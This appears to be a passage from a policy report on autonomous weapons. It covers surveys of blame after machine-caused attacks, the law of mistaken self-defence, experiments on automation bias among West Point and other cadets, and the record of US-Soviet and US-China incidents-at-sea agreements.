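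These respondents and Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's were judging different parties, so the two sets of results may be compatible even though autonomy appears to reduce blame in one and increase it in the other. Someone can excuse an operator because the machine chose the target and, for the same reason, blame the government that fielded it. After the shooting in the strait, A's public might be lenient towards the duty officer who was watching the vessel, while B's advisers demanded a harsher response against A. A's government would misjudge the crisis if it assumed that foreigners would be as forgiving as its own citizens.

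Most of these studies do not cover war between states, and only Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg asked respondents how they would view another country's fatal mistake.

| Study | Respondents | What they judged | Another state's mistaken attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg | US national security experts | Whether a fatal accident deserves retaliation | Yes |
| Zwald and colleagues | US public | Blame on a drone operator for civilian deaths | No |
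| Kneer and Christen | People in the US, Japan and Germany | Responsibility for an autonomous weapon's war crime | No |
| Meier and colleagues | 628 participants | Blame on a person and a machine that both contributed to harm | No |
| *Algorithmic Aversion?* | 999 US citizens | Choice of drone against insurgents | No |

A later experiment includes a hostile state, but only as a target. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a February 2026 summary from the Peace Research Center Prague, describes a survey by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Support for autonomous weapons did not differ significantly between respondents who read that the opponent was a terrorist group and those who read that it was an aggressive state. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support in a similar way in all four countries,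 though overall support was higher in China.

The result makes it more likely that the earlier American findings about insurgents also apply to wars between states. But the respondents were deciding whether their own side should use an autonomous weapon, so the result does not show that victims would judge a rival's weapon by its error rate. It also does not show whether the greater support in China would make Chinese officers more forgiving of a foreign weapon's mistake.

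### What the law makes of a mistaken attack

Legal scholars have begun to work out what one state owes another after such a mistake. In one hypothetical case, State A deploys armed autonomous underwater vehicles that have passed its standard tests and are meant to fire only in response to an attack or an imminent threat of one. Two of State B's warships cross A's territorial sea, exercising innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to pass through a country's coastal waters as long as they don't threaten it. The vehicles mistake the warships for attackers and sink both.

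The UN Charter prohibits the use of force against other states, but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". B would argue that the sinking of two warships is an armed attack, whatever caused it, and A would reply that nobody had decided to attack. Article 51 does not mention intention, but the International Court of Justice gave intention some weight in the Oil Platforms case in 2003, when it considered a missile that Iran had allegedly fired at an American-flagged tanker from more than 100 kilometres away. The court noted that the missile could not have been aimed at that ship and could only have been programmed to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters. Many autonomous weapons would likewise be programmed to hit some target in an area, not a particular one.

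Customary law allows B to use force only if force is necessary, whatever the sinking is called. If B believes A's explanation and A has switched off the vehicles, B has nothing left to defend against. If the other vehicles are still on patrol, B has a much stronger argument for destroying them than for bombing the port they came from. B's legal position depends partly on what A does in the first hours after the accident.

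A also used force, and would claim that its vehicles were acting in self-defence. Neither the Charter nor the general rules on state responsibility specify how careful a state must be about its facts before using force in self-defence. On a strict reading of Article 51, a state has this right only if there really has been an armed attack, so A broke the law however careful it was. The lawyer Marko Milanovic has tentatively suggested a more lenient rule, which would excuse an honest and objectively reasonable mistake made on the spot with no time to deliberate. There is some precedent for this. After the Vincennes shootdown, the United States suggested that a mistake of fact might not make it legally responsible, and several other governments, including Britain, France, Germany and Brazil, seemed to agree.

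The lenient rule is harder to apply to a weapon than to a captain. Captain Rogers's judgement can be assessed from what he knew in the last minutes, but the people responsible for the vehicles made their decisions months or years before the warships arrived. A lawyer would have to ask whether A trained the software on enough good data, tested it in realistic conditions and reviewed it properly before deployment. Some would demand more, such as a very high success rate, attempts by A's own experts to hack the system, and trials against another autonomous system. In the case of the two warships, A might meet the ordinary standard of reasonableness but would probably fail the more demanding one, because such tests should have exposed the error. A would have to prove that it had been careful, and only A has the test records.

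If the attack was unlawful, A owes reparations, and B may press A to comply through countermeasures, which are steps short of force that would otherwise be unlawful. If the mistake was reasonable, A may still have to pay for the damage, although lawyers disagree about this. A reasonable government would also deactivate the vehicles and test them again.

A might instead plead force majeure, meaning that an unforeseeable event beyond its control made compliance impossible. The rules on state responsibility exclude this defence when a state has assumed the risk of the event or helped cause it. This exclusion matters in a second hypothetical case, in which A's underwater vehicles approach B's and use active sonar to identify them. B's vehicles respond by jamming the sonar, A's fire warning shots in response, and B's respond with missiles. Each step follows a rule that someone on land may have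 thought reasonable. Ten years ago the two governments might have claimed that nobody could have foreseen the exchange, but that is much harder to argue now that many states operate such vehicles.

The defence is stronger if an enemy has tampered with the weapon. If another state poisoned the data used to train A's vehicles, A could argue that it had lost control of them, provided that its security and testing had been reasonable. To prove this, A would need to contact the victim immediately and perhaps open its records.

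On the lenient reading of the law, A's responsibility depends on whether it took reasonable care, and a machine's mistake is not inherently worse than a crew's. The experts Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg surveyed, however, did treat it as worse. If governments agreed on a legal standard beforehand, victims might react more predictably, because both sides would know which facts mattered. Establishing those facts would still take time, as it did after the Vincennes shootdown.

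### From a questionnaire to a crisis

Survey experiments are better at showing whether a detail changes people's judgements than at predicting how many people will act on them. Someone who thinks an attack deserves retaliation may not advise a president to order it.

Respondents also answer alone. Lin-Greenberg's survey and wargames gave similar results for lost drones, so individual answers may carry over to group decisions, but no comparable wargame has yet tested the finding about accidents.

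A more serious problem is that the experiment described the event as an accident, which the two governments would dispute in a real crisis. To take invented numbers, suppose that 20 per cent of officers who believe a human accident was genuine would retaliate, compared with 30 per cent for a machine accident, and that 80 per cent of those who do not believe it would retaliate in either case. If everyone believes the explanation, the machine raises retaliation by 10 percentage points. If only half believe it, the machine raises retaliation by only 5 points, from 50 to 55 per cent. But if half believe the human accident was genuine and only 30 per cent believe the machine accident was, retaliation rises from 50 to 65 per cent. Whether people believe a software fault was genuine could therefore matter more than how harshly they judge it.

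Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals, who had no AI, AI as an advisory tool, or AI with authority to decide. According to the VCU Wilder School, participants hesitated when AI was in charge, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence. Whyte (2025) reports a similar wariness of overstepping among national security decision-makers from across the United States. These participants were dealing with their own side's AI, so the results do not contradict Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's. But a questionnaire may miss this reaction, because respondents cannot ask for the vessel's logs before rating an attack. In the strait, B's officers could ask for them, and much would depend on whether A sent them before B had to decide.

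## Experiments on how officers trust and check machine advice

An officer who catches a weapon's mistake in time can keep it from becoming a crisis. Whether in the loop or on the loop, the officer has to avoid both accepting bad advice from the machine (automation bias) and rejecting good advice (algorithm aversion). Researchers can use experiments to measure how often people make each mistake, which they could not do with the accident records.

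### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 1,000 adults in each of nine countries to decide whether military aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or to an adversary. The countries were Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples included only city-dwellers.

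Participants learned to compare three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They had five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback. In each of the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In the first five, they could see enough to work out the answer. In the last five, which were harder, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

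In eight of the nine conditions, a "team member" offered a recommendation after the participant's first answer. The survey described this adviser as a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and said it had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing them. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and participants could then keep their answer or switch. In the ninth condition, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

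People switched their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Advice gives people a reason to switch only when it contradicts them. Since this advice was right at random about half the time, it contradicted them in about half the rounds, however skilled they were. If nearly all the switches happened in those rounds, people switched in almost half of their disagreements with the adviser.

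Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people with middling knowledge of AI were the most likely to switch when the advice came from an algorithm. They measured knowledge with an index combining quiz answers, general familiarity and practical experience. People with the lowest scores switched about 20 per cent of the time, those with middling scores 25 per cent, and those with the highest 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. They interpret the results to mean that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

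The curve is modest, and its upper end depends on only 25 participants who answered both quiz questions correctly. Switching also doesn't necessarily show bias, because a switch can correct a mistake. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Skill mattered about as much as knowledge. People who failed every practice round switched more than 25 per cent of the time after an algorithm's advice, compared with 18 per cent for people with perfect scores.

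### The same task at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become Army officers when they graduate (*What is Human in Judgment*, 2026). The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, offering a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course's points, and 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The average age in both groups was about 22.

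| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched after advice, according to the paper's tables | 14% | 23% |
| Switched after advice, according to its text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched when the adviser was well tested (text) | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was still in testing (text) | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Automation bias, as a share of easier rounds with an algorithm's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
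| Automation bias, estimated for easier rounds in which that advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Algorithm aversion, as a share of easier rounds with an algorithm's advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The paper gives two sets of switching rates without explaining why. For both cadets and the public, the rates in the text are about half those in the tables, which would happen if the text counted only switches towards wrong advice. In both sets, cadets switched about 60 per cent as often as the public.

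The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had finished its testing, while the public hardly reacted. Neither group's switching differed significantly between human and algorithmic advisers. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of "justified confidence", meaning that people trust a system as much as its reliability warrants.

But the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the untested one, so trusting it more did not make the cadets more accurate. They reacted sensibly to what they had read, but an armed force that overstated its testing could mislead its officers in the same way. The experts who advised on the Taiwan Strait wargame, by contrast, hardly reacted to the weapon's accuracy. They were setting policy for a whole carrier group, while the cadets were deciding whether to change one answer.

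The two sets of automation bias rates differ because they have different denominators. The lower rates are 20 of 516 rounds for the cadets and 143 of 1,592 for the public. The totals of 516 and 1,592 are close to the number of easier rounds with an algorithm's advice. In about half of those rounds the advice was right, so nobody could show automation bias in them. The higher rates count only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjust for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and knowledge of it. In both comparisons the cadets' rate was less than half the public's.

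### When refusing advice is only agreement

Kahn and colleagues probably overstate how often participants rejected good advice. They report algorithm aversion in nearly half of the rounds for both groups, but they counted a round as aversion whenever the algorithm was right and the participant did not switch. Their totals appear to include rounds in which the participant's first answer was already right.

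A rough calculation can separate refusals of correct advice from rounds in which participants already agreed with it. The advice was correct in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and they kept their answer in 229 of those. If their first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as in the practice rounds, they already agreed with the algorithm in about 199 of the 258. They therefore refused the advice in about 30 of the 59 rounds in which it could have corrected a mistake, or roughly half. The same calculation for the public, whose practice score was 52 per cent, gives about 304 refusals in 382 rounds, or 80 per cent.

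On these assumptions the cadets were much less averse to machine advice than the public, whereas Kahn and colleagues found no difference. The estimate is uncertain because the test rounds had time limits and partly hidden aircraft, so first answers were probably less accurate than in the practice rounds. Kahn and colleagues' other finding, that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice, depends on the same count. They acknowledge that someone who doesn't switch may be confident in their first answer rather than distrustful of the machine.

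More direct evidence of aversion comes from "Black Box Warfare", a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. According to its abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), two experiments found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, particularly when an attack threatened high collateral damage, and did not find the automation bias that critics of such systems fear. Features that explained the software's advice reduced the aversion. This is encouraging if the personnel still rejected wrong advice, but an explanation can also make a bad recommendation more persuasive. The abstract concerns targeting during a war, when the people using the software know who the enemy is.

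### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point cadets showed less automation bias because of their education. All cadets learn about military technology and responsible decision-making, and the academy teaches them to work with AI. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove this explanation. Nobody assigned cadets to training at random or tested them before and after it, so the comparison does not show that training made them more sceptical. Defense One (2026) nonetheless reported the result as good news that cadets "can be trained" to be more appropriately sceptical.

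The surveys were also three years apart, and young civilians tested in 2025 might have been as careful as the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap doesn't matter much, because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. Yet 14 per cent of the cadets answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, compared with 0.3 per cent of the original public sample, and they attribute some of the cadets' greater familiarity to the AI tools that appeared between the surveys. Many students in 2025 would also have seen a chatbot make a confident mistake, which few people had in 2022.

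The cadets may have differed from the public before they had any training. They had won places at a selective academy, and more than half of those invited did not complete the survey, so those who did may have been unusually interested or conscientious. All the cadets attended the same American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries, and the statistical model did not adjust for nationality.

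Finally, the cadets were better at the task than members of the public, who scored about as well as they would have by guessing. Some of the public's "bias" may therefore have been a reasonable response to not knowing the answer. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five either-or questions are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment probably misses some of the difference. Knowledge of AI did not predict bias in the model, which makes it less likely that courses on AI explain the result. General military training might still explain it. To find out, West Point could randomly choose half of a new class to receive the training first, and give the whole class the aircraft task before and after that half is trained.

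### What senior officers say they trust

Most cadets are many years away from choosing how a weapon operates, so the views of more senior officers matter too. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the armed forces draw their generals and admirals. He used a conjoint survey, which tests the effects of many features at once.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, describes how it worked. Each officer considered a large war against an equally powerful enemy in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology. The officer then read nine profiles of the technology. Every profile listed nine features:

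- the platform, its purpose, its precision and its degree of autonomy
- the number of civilians killed, the number of soldiers saved and its contribution to the mission
- who regulated it and which other country had adopted it

A program chose the setting of each feature at random, and the officer rated the technology from strong distrust to strong trust. Because the settings were random, the other features were roughly balanced between the fully autonomous profiles and those with some human control. The first group's average rating minus the second's therefore estimates the effect of full autonomy alone.

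On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous technology and 0.68 when people kept some control. It was 0.70 at the highest precision and 0.59 at the lowest. Officers trusted fully autonomous technology even less when its purpose was to strike targets. One officer wanted more than 95 per cent accuracy from a strike system with no human to hold accountable. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust 0.31 lower at the highest level of deaths than at the lowest. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation.

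Officers did not trust the technology more when they read that China or Russia had adopted it. Altmann and Sauer argue that the fear of falling behind a rival pushes armed forces towards autonomy. If they are right, that fear may act through governments and procurement offices rather than by changing officers' confidence in the weapons.

The sample in Lushenko's *Trust but verify* (2024) was small, with nearly 100 usable responses that gave more than 800 ratings, and Lushenko says that they do not represent the US armed forces. The officers rated their trust without having to act on it, and they knew how many civilians the technology would kill, which a commander can only estimate. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about advice to leaders in a crisis. He argues that officers probably judge AI similarly at every level of war, but his profiles described technology used by Army forces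 in a war that had already started.

He then extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares students at American universities to become officers. These cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly if these contributed a lot to the mission. This makes it harder to conclude from the West Point study that young officers will be careful. Both results may be right, because someone can approve of an inaccurate weapon in general and still reject its advice when a picture contradicts it.

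### Australian cadets and degrees of autonomy

Galliott and Wyatt, in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report a 2019 survey of more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy on their willingness to deploy with potentially lethal robots at four levels of independence. The vast majority were willing when a human operator controlled the robot, even if it performed some programmed functions by itself.

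At the third level, the robot could decide how to use force in predefined areas without direct human oversight, and 51.7 per cent were willing or somewhat willing. Galliott and Wyatt treat this as a semi-autonomous weapon, but a robot that decides this without further approval is close to A's vessels in the strait, and so to a lethal autonomous weapon system. The fourth level described a machine that had human-like judgement, set its own tasks in any environment and learned from its mistakes, which is far beyond most weapons that people call autonomous.

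About 47 per cent of the trainee officers surveyed opposed deploying with fully autonomous weapons, the survey's fourth level. Opposition was 48.2 per cent in the Army, 50 per cent in the Air Force and 41.9 per cent in the Navy. These figures do not support the article's conclusion that a significant majority would refuse to deploy with such weapons. They are better evidence that trainee officers were divided and many were undecided.

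When asked about risks, 86 per cent of the trainees rated targeting accuracy as important, 83 per cent safety, 75.5 per cent loss of human control and 59.4 per cent accountability. A future officer who worries more about control than about blame might be more likely to step in when a machine goes wrong, but the survey measured the trainees' opinions, not what they would do.

### Training and weapon settings

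Galliott and Wyatt recommend that officers practise with autonomous systems throughout their training, partly to build trust. Familiarity would help officers predict what a weapon will do. But trust alone is a poor aim, since the Patriot operators in Iraq had been trained to trust their software. The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI calls for training to reduce automation bias. That training should teach officers to check advice and to accept it when it's right.

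The aircraft task suggests that practice at identification might help more than lessons about AI, because an operator who is poor at recognising ships will approve many wrong shots even without any bias toward the machine. Assuming again that the cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, they would have made the algorithm's mistake independently in about 59 of the 258 rounds in which it was wrong. In 20 more, they switched to the wrong answer. They would therefore have finished with the machine's mistake in about three rounds in ten, and most of those failures would have had nothing to do with deference.

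Realistic exercises are difficult to design because good systems rarely fail. In the experiment the advice was wrong half the time, so a skilled participant had several chances to catch a mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a review finding that people show more automation bias when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator whose system errs once in 1,000 alerts may never have rejected an alert. Instructors would need to insert false alerts, but not so many that operators learned to ignore real ones. They could also hide the machine's recommendation until the operator gave a first answer, as the experiment did, because Kahn and colleagues report that the best safeguards make users check advice independently.

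For weapon settings, approval is a useful check only if the operator has separate evidence and enough time to look at it. An operator who sees only the software's label delays the decision and adds little judgement. Commanders should be even more cautious about relying on a human on the loop. The aircraft task measured errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, but not errors of omission, in which they fail to act because no alarm has sounded. The officer in A watching the vessels would have to notice on his own that one had misjudged a frigate, and then stop it. The West Point results do not show whether cadets would do that.

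### Stress, rank and nationality

The cadets worked under a tight seven-second limit, but they were under no threat and lost nothing if they were wrong. Lushenko also notes that his survey does not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. Stress and fatigue could lead officers to accept whatever the screen shows, or to cling to their first impression, as the Vincennes crew did when it believed that the airliner was descending.

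The effects of rank and experience are also largely untested. Kahn and colleagues recommend running the task with non-commissioned officers, other services, and mid- and late-career officers. They also suggest team experiments, because standing orders can require everyone to follow an algorithm whatever any one operator thinks. Most of the military evidence comes from the United States, Australia and Israel, which are close partners. Horowitz and Kahn's sample included Chinese and Russian civilians, but Chinese and Russian officers train under different rules, and an American or Australian navy might well face them in a crisis.

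Identifying an aircraft also differs from understanding an attack. The experiments come closest to the position of A's officers, who must decide whether a target is real. B's officers need to know whether the missile that hit their frigate was fired deliberately, and no guide shows them which features to compare. Suppose they put the chance that it was deliberate at 50 per cent, and should strike back if the chance is above 40 per cent. Their software then analyses the missile's track and correctly puts the chance at 20 per cent. If they accept that estimate, they wait. If they distrust it and give it only a quarter of the weight, their own estimate falls only to 42.5 per cent, and they strike back. If the hit was an accident, algorithm aversion would have turned it into a battle. If it was deliberate and the software had wrongly identified it as an accident, the same distrust might have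 saved the squadron.

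## The record of military agreements to avoid incidents

Officers have less to guess about in a crisis if their governments have already agreed how their ships and aircraft will behave near each other. Such an agreement is a confidence-building measure, meaning an agreed exchange of information, rule of conduct or restraint intended to prevent misunderstanding between armed forces. Such measures were in use long before the term. *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* (Griffiths 2010) gives the example of England and Flanders, which agreed in 1297 that their ships would fly their rulers' coats of arms to avoid confusion at sea.

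The best-documented modern example is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 and Russia inherited. It governs how their warships and military aircraft behave near each other on and over the high seas.

### How the 1972 agreement came about

In 1967 American and Soviet warships collided in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. The collisions caused only dents, but Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, said that future orders to American captains should include the possible use of weapons. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the commander of the Soviet navy, replied that it was easy to imagine what would happen if warships started shooting whenever they collided. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea during a series of close passes near the American carrier USS Essex, killing its whole crew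 (Pedrozo 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*).

The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, think fear of escalation was probably the main reason. In the 1940s and 1950s, most of the dangerous encounters had been in the air. They killed many airmen but involved few aircraft, and ground controllers, who had time to think, directed the pilots. By 1970 the Soviet navy could send more than 200 ships on a single exercise, and a collision might have drawn in nearby warships before either government could stop it. A Soviet interpreter said privately that the admirals also worried that some of their young captains lacked the maturity or ship-handling skill to operate close to Americans.

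Soviet interests had changed too, because the Soviet Union now had its own intelligence ships and aircraft off the American coasts, and the US Navy could harass them as easily as Soviet ships harassed American ones. Relations between the two governments were also improving, and both wanted agreements to sign at President Nixon's Moscow summit in May 1972.

Naval staffs negotiated the text in two nine-day sessions. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes the speed to the practical nature of the talks and the lack of political attention. The main dispute was over distance, because the Soviet side wanted to fix how close ships and aircraft could come, while the Americans wanted only general rules of conduct. The historian Richard Moss writes in a U.S. Naval Institute article that the Soviet side gave way on the promise that the two navies could return to the question. They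 never settled it, and in 2016 a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet was still complaining that the agreement specified no distances.

### Rules, signals and the yearly review

Most of the rules concern things that the other crew can see or hear:

- Ships operating close together stay well clear of each other, and a ship that is watching another must not endanger or embarrass it.
- Ships do not hinder the other side's formations, or its carriers while they launch and recover aircraft.
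- Ships use international signals to show what they are doing, including when submarines are exercising nearby.
- Ships and aircraft do not simulate attacks. Ships do not launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges, and aircraft do not perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them.
- Each side gives notice, normally three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.

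A protocol added in 1973 also forbids simulated attacks on the other side's civilian ships. The agreement does not directly affect the size or weaponry of either navy, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

When one side thinks the other has broken a rule, it complains through the naval attachés in the two capitals, without waiting for the foreign ministries. Officers from both navies meet once a year to go through the incidents, with diplomats present only as advisers. The naval historian David Winkler considers the attaché channel and the yearly meetings essential to the agreement's survival, according to McKinney's (2019) review of his book *Incidents at Sea*.

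The meetings depended partly on personal relations. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) describes the first one, held in Washington in May 1973. An airline had left the Soviet delegation's luggage behind, and Vice Admiral Weinel, the head of the American delegation, joked to his counterpart that the Americans had not finished searching it. The Soviet admiral spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was.

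A harder test came in 1980, a few months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. The United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County, a landing ship that was observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed that month. According to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022), the head of the US Navy considered postponing the yearly meeting. A legal adviser objected that the Soviet Union might call a postponement a breach of the agreement, and that the meeting was the proper place to complain about breaches. The American delegation went to Moscow on schedule but turned down the lavish entertainment.

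The complaints could change behaviour on both sides. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that the Americans had raised certain patterns of Soviet harassment at the yearly meetings "and those practices stopped". The US Navy had also changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets objected.

### How far the agreement reduced incidents

Pedrozo, citing another writer, gives the most specific figures, a fall from 100 incidents a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. But Winkler's book, which runs to 2016, lists more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 involving the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies, according to the Naval Historical Foundation (2018). At 40 a year, the Soviet navy alone would have produced that many by 1980. The two counts must have used different thresholds, so we cannot combine them into one trend.

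The fall also can't all be credited to the agreement. Redden and Saunders report that incidents dropped markedly from late 1968 and stayed low through 1969, before talks had begun, partly because the United States had said it was concerned. They rose again with the large Soviet exercise of 1970. Since incidents had fallen that far without an agreement, they might have fallen after 1972 anyway, particularly as relations between the two countries were improving.

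Periods when relations were bad provide better evidence. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides, and Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them. In 1985, well after the friendlier relations of the early 1970s had ended, Lehman, President Reagan's Navy secretary, said that incidents were far less frequent than they had been in the 1960s and early 1970s. He was not a neutral observer, but he had little reason to flatter the Soviet fleet.

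Some episodes also show how the agreement worked in practice. After a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner in September 1983, Soviet ships interfered with the American and Japanese recovery operation. The United States protested as the agreement prescribed, and the US Pacific Fleet's commander recalled that the harassment then stopped. The agreement probably reduced the number of incidents during the 1980s, though nobody can say by how much.

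Nearly all this evidence is American. McKinney points out that Winkler interviewed or corresponded with almost every important American participant but used virtually no Russian sources. We therefore don't know whether Soviet officers thought they were usually at fault.

### Breaches and gaps

CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) cites the Soviet "shouldering" (deliberate bumping) of American warships in the 1980s as an example of a state violating a measure it had agreed to. In the best-known case, which is the one CNAS refers to, two Soviet warships rammed two American warships in February 1988 that were sailing through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert the right of innocent passage. However, the agreement covered only the high seas, so the problem was at least partly a gap in the rules.

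Griffiths thinks both the captains and their governments handled the confrontation well. Each side was acting on orders from the top, and the commanders could talk to each other during it, so neither side mistook the shoving for the start of a battle. Four months later the admirals discussed it frankly at their annual meeting. McKinney reports that the American representative agreed with his Soviet counterpart that such operations were unnecessarily provocative and advised his own government to back off. In September 1989, at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, the Soviet Union acknowledged the right of innocent passage, and the United States accepted that it no longer needed to demonstrate that right in the Black Sea.

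In 1989 the two countries made another agreement, on preventing dangerous military activities, that went beyond encounters at sea. It covered accidental entry into the other side's territory, dangerous use of lasers, interference in designated caution areas, and harmful interference with command-and-control networks. The provision on networks would matter in the strait if B jammed the link to A's vessels. Moss calls the agreement a success, but there are no incident counts for it like those for the 1972 agreement.

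Close passes by Russian aircraft have tested the 1972 rules more recently. In February 2017 a Russian attack aircraft flew within 200 yards of the destroyer USS Porter in the Black Sea, at a height of 300 feet and a speed of more than 500 knots. American rules of engagement oblige a captain to defend the ship if an aircraft shows hostile intent. Moss asks at what point a pass like this one shows it, and suggests that fixed distances would make the answer clearer.

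A ban on simulated attacks makes each remaining threatening approach more likely to be a real attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that crews see 100 threatening approaches during a crisis, of which 99 are mock attacks and one is real. Each approach then has a 1 per cent chance of being real. If the ban removes 90 of the mock attacks, 10 approaches remain and each has a 10 per cent chance of being real. Captains have far fewer occasions to make a mistake, but more reason to fire on each approach. CNAS makes the related point that in a crisis one side may see a violation as a justification for escalating. A direct radio link between captains is therefore an important part of such an agreement, because it lets a captain ask the other side what it is doing.

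Rules and radio contact can do little to stop a government that wants a confrontation. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted drone, over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed in international waters. The US military said that two fighters had dumped fuel on the drone before one hit its propeller, while Russia denied any contact. The 1972 agreement already required pilots to use the greatest caution when approaching the other side's aircraft. CNAS concludes that confidence-building measures would probably not have prevented the collision, because a state can violate an agreement whenever it sees an advantage in doing so.

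The interference was deliberate, though the collision itself may have been an accident. The pilot could also take more risks because nobody was on board the drone. The United States protested but did not retaliate militarily, which is consistent with the results of Lin-Greenberg's wargames. If states usually respond mildly to the loss of a drone, rules that protect drones will be harder to enforce than rules that protect crews.

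### The agreements between the United States and China

In 1998 the United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up regular talks on safety at sea and in the air. Redden and Saunders describe it as vaguer than the 1972 US-Soviet agreement because it lacks detailed rules of conduct. American officers wanted to work out procedures for avoiding collisions, while Chinese officers used the meetings to raise broader political and military issues.

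In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 70 miles from Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, the EP-3 made an emergency landing on the island, and China held the crew for 11 days. Griffiths finds that the agreement did nothing to prevent or resolve the incident. The two militaries held a special meeting about it under the agreement five months later, but their other contacts stayed suspended for more than a year.

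Some American officers then called for a Chinese version of the 1972 agreement. Pedrozo, who had worked on the 1998 negotiations, opposed the idea. He argued that an agreement between navies would not cover most of the harassment, which came from Chinese government agencies and civilian boats. In 2009, for example, two cargo ships working with three Chinese government vessels tried to snag the cable that the American surveillance ship USNS Impeccable was towing, then stopped in front of it and forced it to make an emergency halt. He also argued that such an agreement would wrongly treat China's navy as the equal of the American one. That argument is weaker now, because China had no aircraft carriers when he compared the fleets and has three today.

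Redden and Saunders believed that the existing rules were adequate and that China sometimes chose not to follow them. China regarded American surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, as hostile and illegal. It hoped to persuade the United States to stop the flights and voyages by making them more dangerous. Redden and Saunders compared this to what Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance". A Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about the safety of its people, "but we care about national security more". An agreement to reduce risk does little to restrain a government that is creating the risk on purpose.

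More detailed rules followed anyway. In 2014 the two defence ministries signed the first of their memoranda on how ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. That year the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a regular meeting of the region's navies, adopted the voluntary Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which sets out standard signals and safe conduct. The symposium had said it would not arbitrate disputes arising from an earlier version, so a navy with a complaint had to take it up with the other country.

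CNAS reports that Chinese warships have since come dangerously close to American ones several times, breaking the international collision rules despite the memoranda. One such pass took place in the Taiwan Strait in June 2023, when the two militaries were not holding their regular safety talks. China had suspended the talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, which relays a South China Morning Post report.

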